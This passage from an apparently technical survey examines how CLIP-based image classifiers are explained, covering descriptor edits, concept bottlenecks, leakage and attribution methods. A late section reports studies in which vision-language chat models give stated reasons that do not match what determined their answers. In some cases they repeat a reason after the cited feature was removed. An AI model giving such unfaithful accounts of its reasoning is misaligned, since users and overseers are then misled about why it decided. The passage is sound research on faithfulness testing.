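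Users can edit a name-based classifier in other ways too. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) corrects ten category prompts that gave too much weight to a total of 13 irrelevant concepts. It subtracts a tenth of the concept's embedding from the category's. If **t** is the category's embedding, **w** the concept's and **v** the image's, then

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{t}-0.1\,\mathbf{w})=\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}-0.1\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

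so the category loses a tenth of the image's score for the concept. Suppose the concept is "jungle", which scores 24 on a jungle photograph and 18 on a street scene. The tiger's score falls by 2.4 points in the jungle and 1.8 in the street. Only the difference of 0.6 responds to the jungle, and the other 1.8 points are a penalty on tigers everywhere. (Rescaling the edited embedding to length one would change these figures.) The paper chose the factor of 0.1 by trial and error on training data, and the edited prompts did respond less to the irrelevant concepts.

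Averaging descriptor scores has no equivalent of this subtraction. Writing "which is not in a jungle" is a poor substitute because, as Pham and colleagues point out, CLIP's text encoder handles negation badly.

### Categories newer than CLIP

Descriptors should be more useful when CLIP doesn't know the name. Menon and Vondrick tested this with two things that became widely known after CLIP's training: the Ever Given, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and Wordle, a word game that went viral in January 2022. They mixed photographs of each into the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, ranked all the images by score, and counted how many of the added photographs were in the top ten.

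| | Name alone | Descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle | 0% | 100% |
| Ever Given | 10% | 100% |

Given only the names, CLIP matched "Wordle game" to keyboards. It found only one photograph of the Ever Given, and that one showed the ship's name on the hull, so CLIP may just have read the name.

The number of photographs is unclear. Menon and Vondrick write that they added five images per category, but the share found among five images could only be a multiple of 20%. They later mention the other nine Ever Given images, which implies that there were ten and is consistent with the 10% figure. Either way, the result is based on two categories and at most a few dozen photographs.

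Still, the difference is large, and adding random words to an unfamiliar name could hardly put every Wordle screenshot at the top of 50,000 images. The Ever Given result is also impressive because ImageNet already has a container ship category, and a text that conveyed only "container ship" would probably have ranked some of those images above the new photographs. CLIP must have responded to something more specific, perhaps the green hull or the word "Evergreen" painted on it.

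The test doesn't show that the information had to be a list of descriptors. A user who knows what Wordle is could search for "a grid of green and yellow letter tiles". *EvdCLIP* (2025), which adds descriptions to image searches, gives a similar example. CLIP returns poor results for "Shandong ship" and the right ones when a description identifies the ship as an aircraft carrier, but "Shandong aircraft carrier" might have worked too.

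Finding images is also easier than classifying them among many similar categories. Pham and colleagues tested unfamiliar names on a larger scale by replacing the common names of birds with scientific ones, such as *Passerina ciris* for the painted bunting. On the 200 species in CUB, accuracy fell to 5.95% with scientific names alone and to 7.66% with descriptors added. On two larger bird datasets, with 555 and 1,486 categories, descriptors added 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. Descriptors helped on all three datasets but recovered very little of the accuracy CLIP lost without the common names. Wordle may have been easier because few ImageNet categories apart from crossword puzzles look much like it.

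### A control for edits

An edit can improve accuracy even if CLIP ignores the feature it describes, because new words shift the score in ways that have little to do with their meaning and the best-of-five rule adds a further advantage. An edit of equal length with irrelevant words would serve as a control. In the wedding experiment, this would mean four more lists in which the groom wears something no tradition calls for, such as an apron or a raincoat, scored by the same best-of-five rule.

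| Texts for "wedding" | Weddings recognised (of 40) | Other images labelled "wedding" (of 49,950) |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 14 | 8 |
| Five lists, appropriate clothing | 31 | 60 |
| Five lists, irrelevant clothing | 20 | 55 |
| Five specific names | 29 | 40 |

The edit raises the number of weddings recognized from 14 to 31. An edit that describes irrelevant clothing still gains six, so only 11 of the 17 additional weddings depend on describing the right clothing. The specific names do almost as well as the edited descriptors and cause fewer false alarms.

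An easier check, which needs no new texts, is to record which of the five lists scored highest for each wedding photograph. If the edit works as intended, the dashiki list should usually score highest on the West African photographs and the kimono list on the Japanese ones. If one list scores highest everywhere, its wording probably just suits CLIP.

No published study seems to have run the irrelevant-word control on the wedding edit. In the closest experiment, Pham and colleagues gave each bird descriptors from other species, which lowered the accuracy of Menon and Vondrick's classifier by only about a percentage point. In one of their examples, the classifier correctly labels a photograph as a blue jay both before and after the swap. If wrong descriptors leave the answer unchanged, a user shouldn't expect correcting a single phrase to have much effect.

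Editing the descriptors has more effect in PEEB, Pham and colleagues' classifier, which leaves out the category names. It finds 12 parts of the bird in the photograph, compares each part with the descriptor for that part, and adds up the results. Swapping the descriptors lowers its accuracy on CUB from 64.33% to 0.88%. Unlike the basic method, PEEB needed training on a large collection of bird images.

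To add the eastern bluebird to PEEB, Pham and colleagues copied the 12 descriptors of the indigo bunting, another blue bird, and rewrote the ones for the throat and wings. PEEB then labelled as a bluebird a photograph it had previously labelled as a bunting. The ten unchanged descriptors contribute equally to both species' scores, so the difference between the scores depends only on the two edited descriptors. Menon and Vondrick's texts include the species name, so even unchanged descriptors would contribute differently to the two scores.

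That example is a single photograph, but Pham and colleagues also report that correcting some of the CUB descriptors raised accuracy by about 10 points for the species concerned. When they checked GPT-4's descriptors for 20 birds by hand, on average 45% of them didn't match the bird.

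## Learning descriptor weights from labelled images

Averaging gives every descriptor on a category's list the same weight, however useful it is. With labelled images, one can learn the weights instead. The usual design is a concept bottleneck model in which all categories share one pool of descriptors. The descriptors normally leave out the category names.

### From an average to a weighted sum

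If the pool has *K* descriptors with embeddings **t**₁ to **t**_K, and **v** is the image embedding, the score of category *c* is

$$z_c(x)=b_c+\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_{c,i}\,s_i,\qquad s_i=\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constants *b* until the correct category usually scores highest on the labelled images, while CLIP stays fixed. Many versions also penalise large weights, which pushes some of them to zero. Descriptor *i* contributes *w_{c,i} s_i* to the score of category *c*. An equal-weight average is the special case in which a category's own *n* descriptors each have weight 1/*n* and all others have weight zero.

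A learned weight can be negative, so spots can count against "tiger". But the raw contributions are easy to misread, because CLIP's similarities are nearly always positive and fall within a narrow range. Here is an invented example for a photograph of a tiger, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Descriptor | Score | Average over all photographs | Weight for "tiger" | Weight × score | Weight × (score − average) |
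|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 24.0 | 20.0 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| spots | 21.0 | 20.0 | −0.4 | −8.4 | −0.4 |
| long tail | 22.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 | 13.2 | 0.3 |

Subtracting the averages, the stripes matter most in this photograph. The tail has the largest score before subtraction, 13.2 points, but nearly all of that would be there for any photograph. The two totals, 16.8 and 1.9, differ by a constant that *b* can absorb, so subtracting the averages doesn't change the decision.

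The method is no longer zero-shot, since the weights are learned from labelled images of the categories. Adding a category therefore requires labelled images as well as a name. Descriptors are also harder to edit, because rewriting one changes the score of every category that gives it weight, and those weights were learned for the old wording.

### Large pools and small ones

*Language in a Bottle* (2022) introduced LaBo, one of the best-known bottlenecks of this kind. GPT-3 writes candidate descriptors for each category, and a search keeps those that separate the categories well without repeating each other. LaBo then multiplies the image's similarities to these descriptors by a learned weight matrix to score each category. A softmax keeps the weights positive, so a descriptor can count against a category only by raising other categories' scores more. The paper reports accuracy similar to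 black-box models.

The default is 50 descriptors per category, or 10,000 for the 200 birds in CUB. That is too many contributions for a person to read, so Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, looked for a much smaller pool. They first trained *K* vectors to classify the labelled photographs, with a penalty that kept the vectors close to the embeddings of descriptors. They then replaced each vector with the nearest unused GPT-3 descriptor and trained a linear layer on the similarities between the images and the chosen descriptors.

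With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, 32 descriptors gave 60.27% accuracy on CUB, compared with 40.58% for 32 drawn at random from the same pool. LaBo needed 200 descriptors to reach 60.93%.

The selected texts are not always good descriptions. The eight chosen for 397 kinds of ImageNet animal include "English setters are bred in England", which names a breed and describes nothing visible. Yan and colleagues also tried choosing CUB descriptors from a pool written for all of ImageNet's categories. Accuracy with 32 descriptors was 60.41%, about the same as with the pool written for these birds. (ImageNet includes many birds, so the second pool was not wholly unsuitable.)

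A user can correct a decision by changing a score. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels a least auklet as a rhinoceros auklet, and lowering the score for "overall yellowish coloration" from 0.209 to 0.179 corrects the prediction. That is a change of 3 points on the × 100 scale, which is large for a CLIP score. The user also has to know the right answer first.

### Why random words can do as well

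Yan and colleagues compared GPT-3's descriptors with random phrases of one to five English words, such as "boy champagne". On CUB, 512 random phrases gave accuracy as high as 512 descriptors did, and cutting the number to 256 made little difference. With 64, the accuracy of the random phrases fell sharply.

They are right that 512 random text embeddings preserve all the information in a 512-number image embedding, but this only requires that no phrase's embedding is a weighted sum of the others. They suggest it happens because random text embeddings are almost at right angles to each other, which is doubtful, since embeddings from one encoder tend to crowd into a narrow cone.

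A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the image embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and two meaningless phrases have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. The phrases' scores are 0.80 and 0.96. The first score is the image's first coordinate, and 1.25 × 0.96 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.6 recovers the second. With suitable weights, a linear classifier on these two scores can therefore match any linear classifier on the image embedding. With 64 phrases and 512 dimensions, the scores can't recover most of the image embedding, so it matters which 64 directions the phrases cover.

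Phrases that are too alike lose information in practice. Yan and colleagues tested phrases made of a random colour followed by "wings". These did worse than random words in large pools but better in small ones.

As with the plain average, the weights and texts affect a category's score only through one vector, here the weighted sum of the descriptor embeddings. If *K* is larger than 512, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same vector, and so the same decision on every image. The penalty on large weights picks one of these sets, so the resulting explanation depends on the penalty as well as on what the classifier does.

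Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, find the same problem in bottlenecks that learn the concept scores with one linear layer and the categories with another, since two linear layers in a row amount to a single one. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, such models exceeded 85% accuracy even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

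To fix this, they add a non-linear layer before the concept scores, and they report that accuracy then depends on whether the concepts are relevant. This result may be less secure than it sounds, because they train the layer to reproduce a vision-language model's similarities. If it did so perfectly, enough random strings would again capture that model's entire embedding.

### Leakage

A concept score leaks if it carries information about the category beyond what the named concept provides. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly labels people as male or female but gives a wrong explanation, because its score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team.

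Leakage can occur even when the concepts and categories are trained separately. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that classified numbers as even or odd using concepts irrelevant to that task. The first part of the model learned only the concepts, and the second part then learned the task from the first part's concept scores. The model was 69% accurate, where chance was 50%. Random concepts also leaked information, and adding more of them increased the leakage.

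Results with the human labels for CUB suggest something similar in CLIP. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on people's yes-or-no answers for 32 attributes, and it identified 10.11% of the birds. A classifier trained on CLIP's similarities to human-designed attributes identified 28.69%. They explained the difference by noise in the human labels. CLIP's graded scores also convey how clearly a feature shows, which yes-or-no answers can't. But the scores could equally reflect the bird's overall appearance.

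One common measure, concept-task leakage, compares the predicted score *p_i* of each concept with its true value *a_i*. For a category label *Y*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a formula equivalent to

$$\text{leakage}_i=\frac{\max\{I(p_i,Y)-I(a_i,Y),\ 0\}}{H(Y)}$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and *H(Y)* is the total uncertainty about the category. A value of 0.1 means the predicted score removes an extra tenth of that uncertainty. A companion measure does the same for pairs of concepts.

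A model can have a low value without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck and 0.0017 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's value is so low because it predicts the category from the image, not from the concepts.

### The contributions that nobody reads

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) built a CLIP concept bottleneck for 200 everyday activities, using objects and places that GPT-3 associated with them. The bottleneck reached 41.51% accuracy, compared with 30.74% for zero-shot CLIP and 44.10% for a classifier trained directly on the image embeddings.

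For one photograph labelled "frying", the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as a stove, a kitchen and an oven. But 332 concepts had non-zero contributions, and the 307 outside the top 25 added up to about as much as the top eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the 25 largest contributions for each category, the answer changed from "frying" to "cooking", with "frying" second. An explanation listing only the top 25 would have looked convincing but omitted the smaller contributions that put "frying" ahead of "cooking".

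This example is only one photograph, in which the model narrowly confused two similar activities. A stove is evidence for both, so ranking the concepts by their contribution to the margin, (*w*_frying − *w*_cooking) × score, might have given a shorter and more accurate explanation. The small contributions may not be leakage, since many weak but relevant clues can add up.

A second experiment is better evidence of leakage. To reduce gender bias, Tong and colleagues removed the concepts most associated with gender and retrained the model. It became no fairer, probably because the new weights recovered the same information from other concepts. Setting those concepts' scores to zero without retraining reduced the bias by at most half a percentage point.

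Using fewer concepts per image also helps. Accuracy is 37.5% when the model keeps only the 30 highest scores for each image and sets the rest to zero, compared with only about 12% when the penalty is used to cut the weights to about 31 contributions per category.

### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined bottlenecks that learn 112 bird attributes from human labels instead of taking them from CLIP. They first trained classifiers on people's attribute labels for each photograph, without the image. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. This is a rough guide rather than a ceiling, because only one person labelled each photograph and the labels contain mistakes. Widely used bottlenecks, however, exceed 70%.

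The usual training labels are part of the reason. Every photograph of a species is given the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, so a model can predict all the labels correctly by recognising the species, without detecting any of the attributes. Labelling by species also means that the labels don't match the individual photographs about 18% of the time.

To find where the extra accuracy comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image could affect each attribute score. They trained the models on attributes alone, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to the scores.

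| Image encoder | Largest area behind one score | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowers attribute accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. Most of the species information in the ResNet's scores therefore seems to come from outside the patch. The 29-point drop isn't an exact measure of leakage, because the encoders differ in other ways and a small patch can miss a real shape or pattern. Training the BagNet-33 model on species as well raised species accuracy to 55.0% but cut attribute accuracy to 70.6%.

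Even with small patches, the model can score an attribute from the wrong part of the image. With the majority-vote labels, scores for head attributes peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body attributes peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The model often scored body, wing and tail attributes from the head, which is a good clue to the species. Labels for individual photographs raised the body figure to 46%.

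The audit also covers concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector as well as a visible score. Blurring the relevant part of the bird changed the species prediction in 19.4% of cases but lowered the attribute's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone looking at the scores would have had little idea why the prediction changed.

CLIP's descriptor scores also depend on the whole image, and in the earlier test of concept hallucination, these scores barely differed between cats with visible tails and cats without. A CLIP bottleneck could therefore have the same problem, though the audit's percentages don't apply to it.

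### Reducing leakage, or making use of it

Moreau and colleagues add concept-task leakage to the training loss of their model, f-CBM, which takes both images and text. The model replaces each weight with a learned curve, so a concept's contribution can level off at high scores. The contributions still add up to the category score.

On news articles in four categories, f-CBM's accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 98.5% for the same CLIP model without a bottleneck. Its leakage was 0.005, compared with 0.388 for a bottleneck trained without these changes. On 15 CUB species, f-CBM reached 79.3% and the model without a bottleneck 91.3%, so the restriction can still reduce accuracy substantially. f-CBM also doesn't always have the lowest leakage. With the larger CLIP model on the birds, its leakage was 0.045, while a bottleneck whose final layer was trained on annotated concept values had leakage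 of 0.025 but was 13 points less accurate.

Moreau and colleagues also replaced predicted concept scores with the annotated ones. On the news articles, f-CBM was the only model that kept improving as they corrected more concepts. Replacing the scores is a useful way to test whether the final layer uses them consistently with the annotations. However, the annotations for the news photographs and birds are themselves similarity scores from CLIP models. If CLIP scores "tail" highly for any cat, the "true" value contains the same error, and the leakage measure can't detect it.

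Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are usually incomplete. A model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information another way. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the list lacks and stays separate from the part of the model that a user corrects.

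His main example is a leaky model with only 22 CUB attributes and 500 extra unnamed values. It is also trained to classify images correctly when the true attributes are filled in. It reached 73.31% accuracy, while a model restricted to the 22 attributes reached 47.61%. Both models detected the attributes about equally well, and correcting attributes improved the leaky model's answers too. For a typical species, 4.31 of the five largest weights were the same in both models, close to the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the restricted model.

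These results show that a user can correct a model despite leakage. They are weaker evidence that the named attributes explain its decisions. The 500 unnamed values account for the 26-point gain, and agreement on the five largest weights leaves out the many small contributions that changed the answer in the frying example. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but considers them useful.

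### When a learned weight is informative

Learned weights can show that the classifier ignores a descriptor or counts it against a category, which an equal-weight average can't. This works only if the pool of descriptors is small enough for their meaning to matter. Yan and colleagues' 32 descriptors are more likely to meet that condition than LaBo's 10,000. Three checks help decide whether to trust the weights.

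1. Train the same model with an equal number of random phrases. If accuracy is similar, it doesn't depend on what the descriptors mean.
2. Keep only the contributions that the explanation would mention, measured against the closest rival, and count how often the decision stays the same.
3. Retrain on another sample of labelled images. If accuracy holds but the weights move between descriptors, the individual weights mean little.

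If a model passes all three, its weights show fairly accurately which scores drive its decisions. But a large weight on "yellow beak" applies to CLIP's score for those words, and testing whether that score depends on the beak itself requires photographs with and without yellow beaks.

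## Explaining the name-based decision without replacing it

The scores of a description-based classifier can't explain why CLIP chose a category from the names alone, because the two procedures are different classifiers. Let **v** be the image embedding, **t**_c the embedding of category *c*'s name and **m**_c the average of its descriptor texts. The margins of *c* over a rival *r* are

$$\text{names: }\ \mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{t}_c-\mathbf{t}_r)\qquad\qquad\text{descriptions: }\ \mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{m}_c-\mathbf{m}_r)$$

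The descriptor scores account exactly for the margin on the right but don't appear in the margin on the left, even when both classifiers predict "tiger". The name-based classifier might have responded mostly to the jungle, and the description-based one mostly to the stripes.

Sammani and Deligiannis raise a similar objection to concept bottlenecks. Training a new classifier on concept scores shows which concepts that classifier learned to use, but CLIP's decision rule was different. The objection also applies to averaged descriptors, which change the decision rule without any training.

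Someone who is free to choose a classifier may be content to use the description-based one and read its scores. But someone who has to account for an existing name-based system's decisions needs a method that explains that system. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) gives a standard for judging such methods. If an explanation marks a feature as important, changing that feature should change the model's output.

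### Descriptors that fit both the image and the name

Sammani and Deligiannis look for descriptors that connect what the image encoder and the text encoder each respond to. They call this mutual knowledge. Their method leaves CLIP unchanged.

1. Pool Menon and Vondrick's ImageNet descriptors without the category names, which gives 4,229 different phrases.
2. Split the image's patches into two groups by how similar their features are, and keep the more prominent group, which is usually the object.
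3. Divide that region into five parts, such as a dog's snout and ears.
4. Draw a red circle around each part, embed the marked image, and find up to three descriptors that fit it. Optimal transport discourages different parts from getting the same descriptor.
5. Find the descriptors whose text embeddings are closest to that of the predicted category's name.
6. Report the descriptors that appear on both lists.

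For a bluetick coonhound, a breed of dog, the shared descriptors are about the snout, such as its being long and wrinkled.

To test the image side, the researchers blurred parts of the image one at a time, starting with the most important, and tracked the score of the predicted category. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 2.42 to 2.46, compared with 2.92 to 3.15 for three alternatives that need training. In the reverse test, which adds the parts back to a blurred image, two of the alternatives did better.

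These tests, like a heatmap, can't separate the effect of a snout's length from that of its colour or wrinkles. The descriptors affect only the order in which the parts disappear. The text side depends on similarities between texts, and *Cross the Gap* points out that CLIP's training doesn't directly constrain these.

Sammani and Deligiannis check the shared descriptors only indirectly. They remove the image-side descriptors one by one and measure how quickly the mutual information between the two lists falls. Among Vision Transformers, the models that retain more mutual information are also more accurate on ImageNet. The relationship doesn't hold across designs, since a ConvNeXt model with 71.22% accuracy scores slightly lower on this measure than a ResNet with 58.42%. Even a perfect correlation between models wouldn't show that the listed descriptors determined a particular answer. The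 published derivation also has a sign error, because it starts by subtracting one term and ends by adding it. The two versions change in opposite directions when the lists share more descriptors, so anyone reusing the measure would need to check the code.

The second step is a bigger problem for finding hidden criteria. If the method keeps the tiger and discards the jungle around it, it can't show that CLIP relied on the jungle. Blurring everything outside the prominent region lowers the accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 61.66% to 58.09%, so the region contains most of the information CLIP uses, but the rest of the image affects some decisions.

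### Splitting the score into concepts

EZPC, the method in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, splits a category's score into contributions from thousands of concepts. Each concept has a vector **a**_j, which starts as the CLIP embedding of a phrase such as "has feathers". The score of category *c* is

$$z_c=\sum_j(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_j)(\mathbf{t}_c\cdot\mathbf{a}_j)$$

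A concept contributes most when it fits both the image and the category name. Training adjusts the vectors to keep the softmax percentages close to CLIP's and each vector close to its original phrase. CLIP itself doesn't change, and training requires images and category names but no concept labels.

Without training, the method is about 1% accurate on a 100-category version of ImageNet, probably because the phrases' embeddings are so alike (their average similarity is 0.69) that what they share outweighs the differences between categories. After training, its accuracy is within about a percentage point of CLIP's.

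The paper calls the explanations faithful by construction because the contributions add up to EZPC's score, but that score only approximates CLIP's. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the two choose the same category for 92.92% of images on the 100-category ImageNet and 72.37% on the full one. So for more than a quarter of the images in the full ImageNet, EZPC explains an answer that CLIP didn't give. The two can disagree often even when their accuracy is similar. On Places365, EZPC is about a point less accurate than CLIP, yet they disagree on one image in five.

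To test faithfulness, the paper removes the ten concepts that contribute most to a prediction. This changes the answer for 16.9% of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. The test is weak, because subtracting the ten largest terms of a sum naturally lowers it more than subtracting ten random ones. The test also recalculates EZPC's score without running CLIP again. The result could even count against short explanations, since 83% of the answers stay the same after all ten listed concepts are removed. On average, 490 concepts per image contribute noticeably.

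The trained vectors may also no longer match the meaning of their labels. Their average similarity to their original phrases is 0.65, slightly lower than the 0.69 between two different phrases before training. This comparison may exaggerate the change, because training could have shifted all the vectors together and preserved the differences between them. Giving more weight to matching CLIP's percentages improves accuracy, but the explanations in the paper's examples then list concepts unrelated to the image. A user may therefore have to choose between a closer copy of CLIP and a more readable explanation.

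### Similarity and influence

A phrase can describe an image well even if it is unrelated to the model's classification. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) therefore introduce FaithTrace, which ranks phrases by their influence on the output. It explains ordinary image classifiers, which turn an image into a list of features **z** and then compute an output *g_c*(**z**) for each category.

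1. Train a linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP's image embeddings, so that text can be compared with them.
2. Collect 130 short phrases. A language model writes 100 from the category name, and a model that also sees the image writes 30.
3. For each phrase, find the direction in which a small change to the features most increases their similarity to the phrase. Scale this direction to length one and call it **d**.
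4. Calculate how fast the category's output rises in that direction, and report the phrases with the highest values.

For a small step of size ε, the change in the output is approximately

$$g_c(\mathbf{z}+\varepsilon\mathbf{d})-g_c(\mathbf{z})\approx\varepsilon\,\nabla g_c(\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

where ∇*g_c* is the gradient, which records how the output responds to each feature.

This invented example has three features in CLIP's space, so it needs no map. The image has features (1, 0, 0). The output is 5*z*₁ + *z*₂ + 3*z*₃ for "tiger" and 4*z*₁ + *z*₂ for "leopard", so "tiger" scores higher, 5 to 4. Each phrase's direction is its embedding minus its component along the image, which gives (0, 1, 0) for grass and (0, 0, 1) for stripes. The last three columns show the effect of a step of 0.1 along each direction.

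| Phrase | Embedding | Similarity × 100 | Tiger | Leopard | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tall grass | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 28 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| stripes | (0.24, 0, 0.97) | 24 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |

"Tall grass" fits the image better than "stripes" but has no effect on the choice. FaithTrace would rank "stripes" higher but still give the grass a positive score, because it uses only the tiger's output. Ranking phrases by their effect on the margin would avoid scoring the grass positively.

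Yamauchi and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with five classifiers. Moving the features towards the phrase most similar to the image lowered the predicted category's output in 42.1% of cases for a Vision Transformer and 39.0% for a ResNet-50, so a phrase's similarity to the image is a poor guide to its influence on the output. For phrases selected by FaithTrace, the figures were 0.7% and 3.6%, but these are less informative because FaithTrace selects phrases by the same quantity that the test measures.

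They also moved the features by up to 32% of their length and recorded a confidence score between 0 and 1, based on the margin. For ResNet-50, moving towards FaithTrace's top three phrases raised confidence by a total of 0.032 over six step sizes, compared with 0.0002 for the most similar phrases. Both effects are small, perhaps because the classifier was already confident about most images. On 100 misclassified images, moving towards FaithTrace's phrases raised confidence by a total of 0.138.

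The method also looks most useful on misclassified images. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, the most similar phrase was "bird in motion", but FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat". Most of the heron's training photographs show wetlands, so the background is a plausible cause of the error.

All five classifiers learned from images without captions, and CLIP served only to connect their features with text. If we apply the same definition to CLIP's name-based decision, the influence of a phrase with embedding **u** is

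$$\frac{\mathbf{t}_c\cdot\mathbf{u}-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_c)(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u})}{\sqrt{1-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u})^2}}$$

The similarity between the two texts, **t**_c · **u**, might be around 0.8. The part that depends on the image is much smaller, about 0.07 if the image has similarities of 0.28 and 0.25 with the texts. The ranking would therefore be almost the same for every photograph, and "stripes" could appear influential for "tiger" even if no stripes were visible. Explaining a single decision requires knowing both whether the feature is present and how much the output depends on it. EZPC multiplies two quantities of this kind, but they describe its approximation of CLIP rather than CLIP itself.

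### Reasons from chat models

Chat models that accept images can name an object and give a reason, but the reason may not match what determined the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests eight open models on 5,307 pairs of images that differ by one removed object. It compares how much the removal changes the answer probabilities with whether the model's reasoning mentions the object. The models sometimes left out an object whose removal had a large effect and mentioned one whose removal had little. Explanations written after the answer matched the effects better than reasoning written before it. An earlier study, *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025), found that models rarely mention subtle visual cues that bias their answers.

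Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, instead edit a feature that the model cited as its reason and ask the question again. One model identified a racket by its strings, and gave the same answer and reason after an edit replaced the strings with a solid surface. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave an answer and a reason that both fitted the edited image 60% of the time. This fell to 54% when a different language model chose the features and judged the answers. Ding and colleagues point out that passing the test doesn't prove that the stated reason was the internal cause of the answer. Both sets of tests used questions about scenes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so current models might do better when naming a category.

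The same kind of edit can test CLIP's name-based decision directly. Suppose "tiger" leads "leopard" by 3.0 points on a photograph. Removing the stripes reduces the lead by 1.6 points, while an equally large edit to the grass reduces it by 0.2, so the stripes account for roughly 1.4 points of the original lead. This test requires no descriptors, but the user has to think of the stripes first.

### The approaches compared

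The table sets these methods beside the descriptor scores.

| Approach | Classifier explained | Extra training | Editable criteria | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor scores | the description-based classifier | none | yes, by rewriting descriptors | scores for images with and without a feature |
| Mutual knowledge | name-based CLIP | none | no | blurring parts of the image; comparison of 13 CLIP models |
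| EZPC | a trained approximation of name-based CLIP | concept vectors | only in the approximation | removing concepts from its own score; agreement with CLIP |
| FaithTrace | image classifiers trained without text | a map to CLIP's embeddings | no | moving the features towards or away from a phrase |
| Stated reasons | the chat model itself | none | no, though the user can change the prompt | removing objects or editing cited features |
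| Image edits | name-based CLIP | none | no | the edit is itself the test, if a control edit has less effect |
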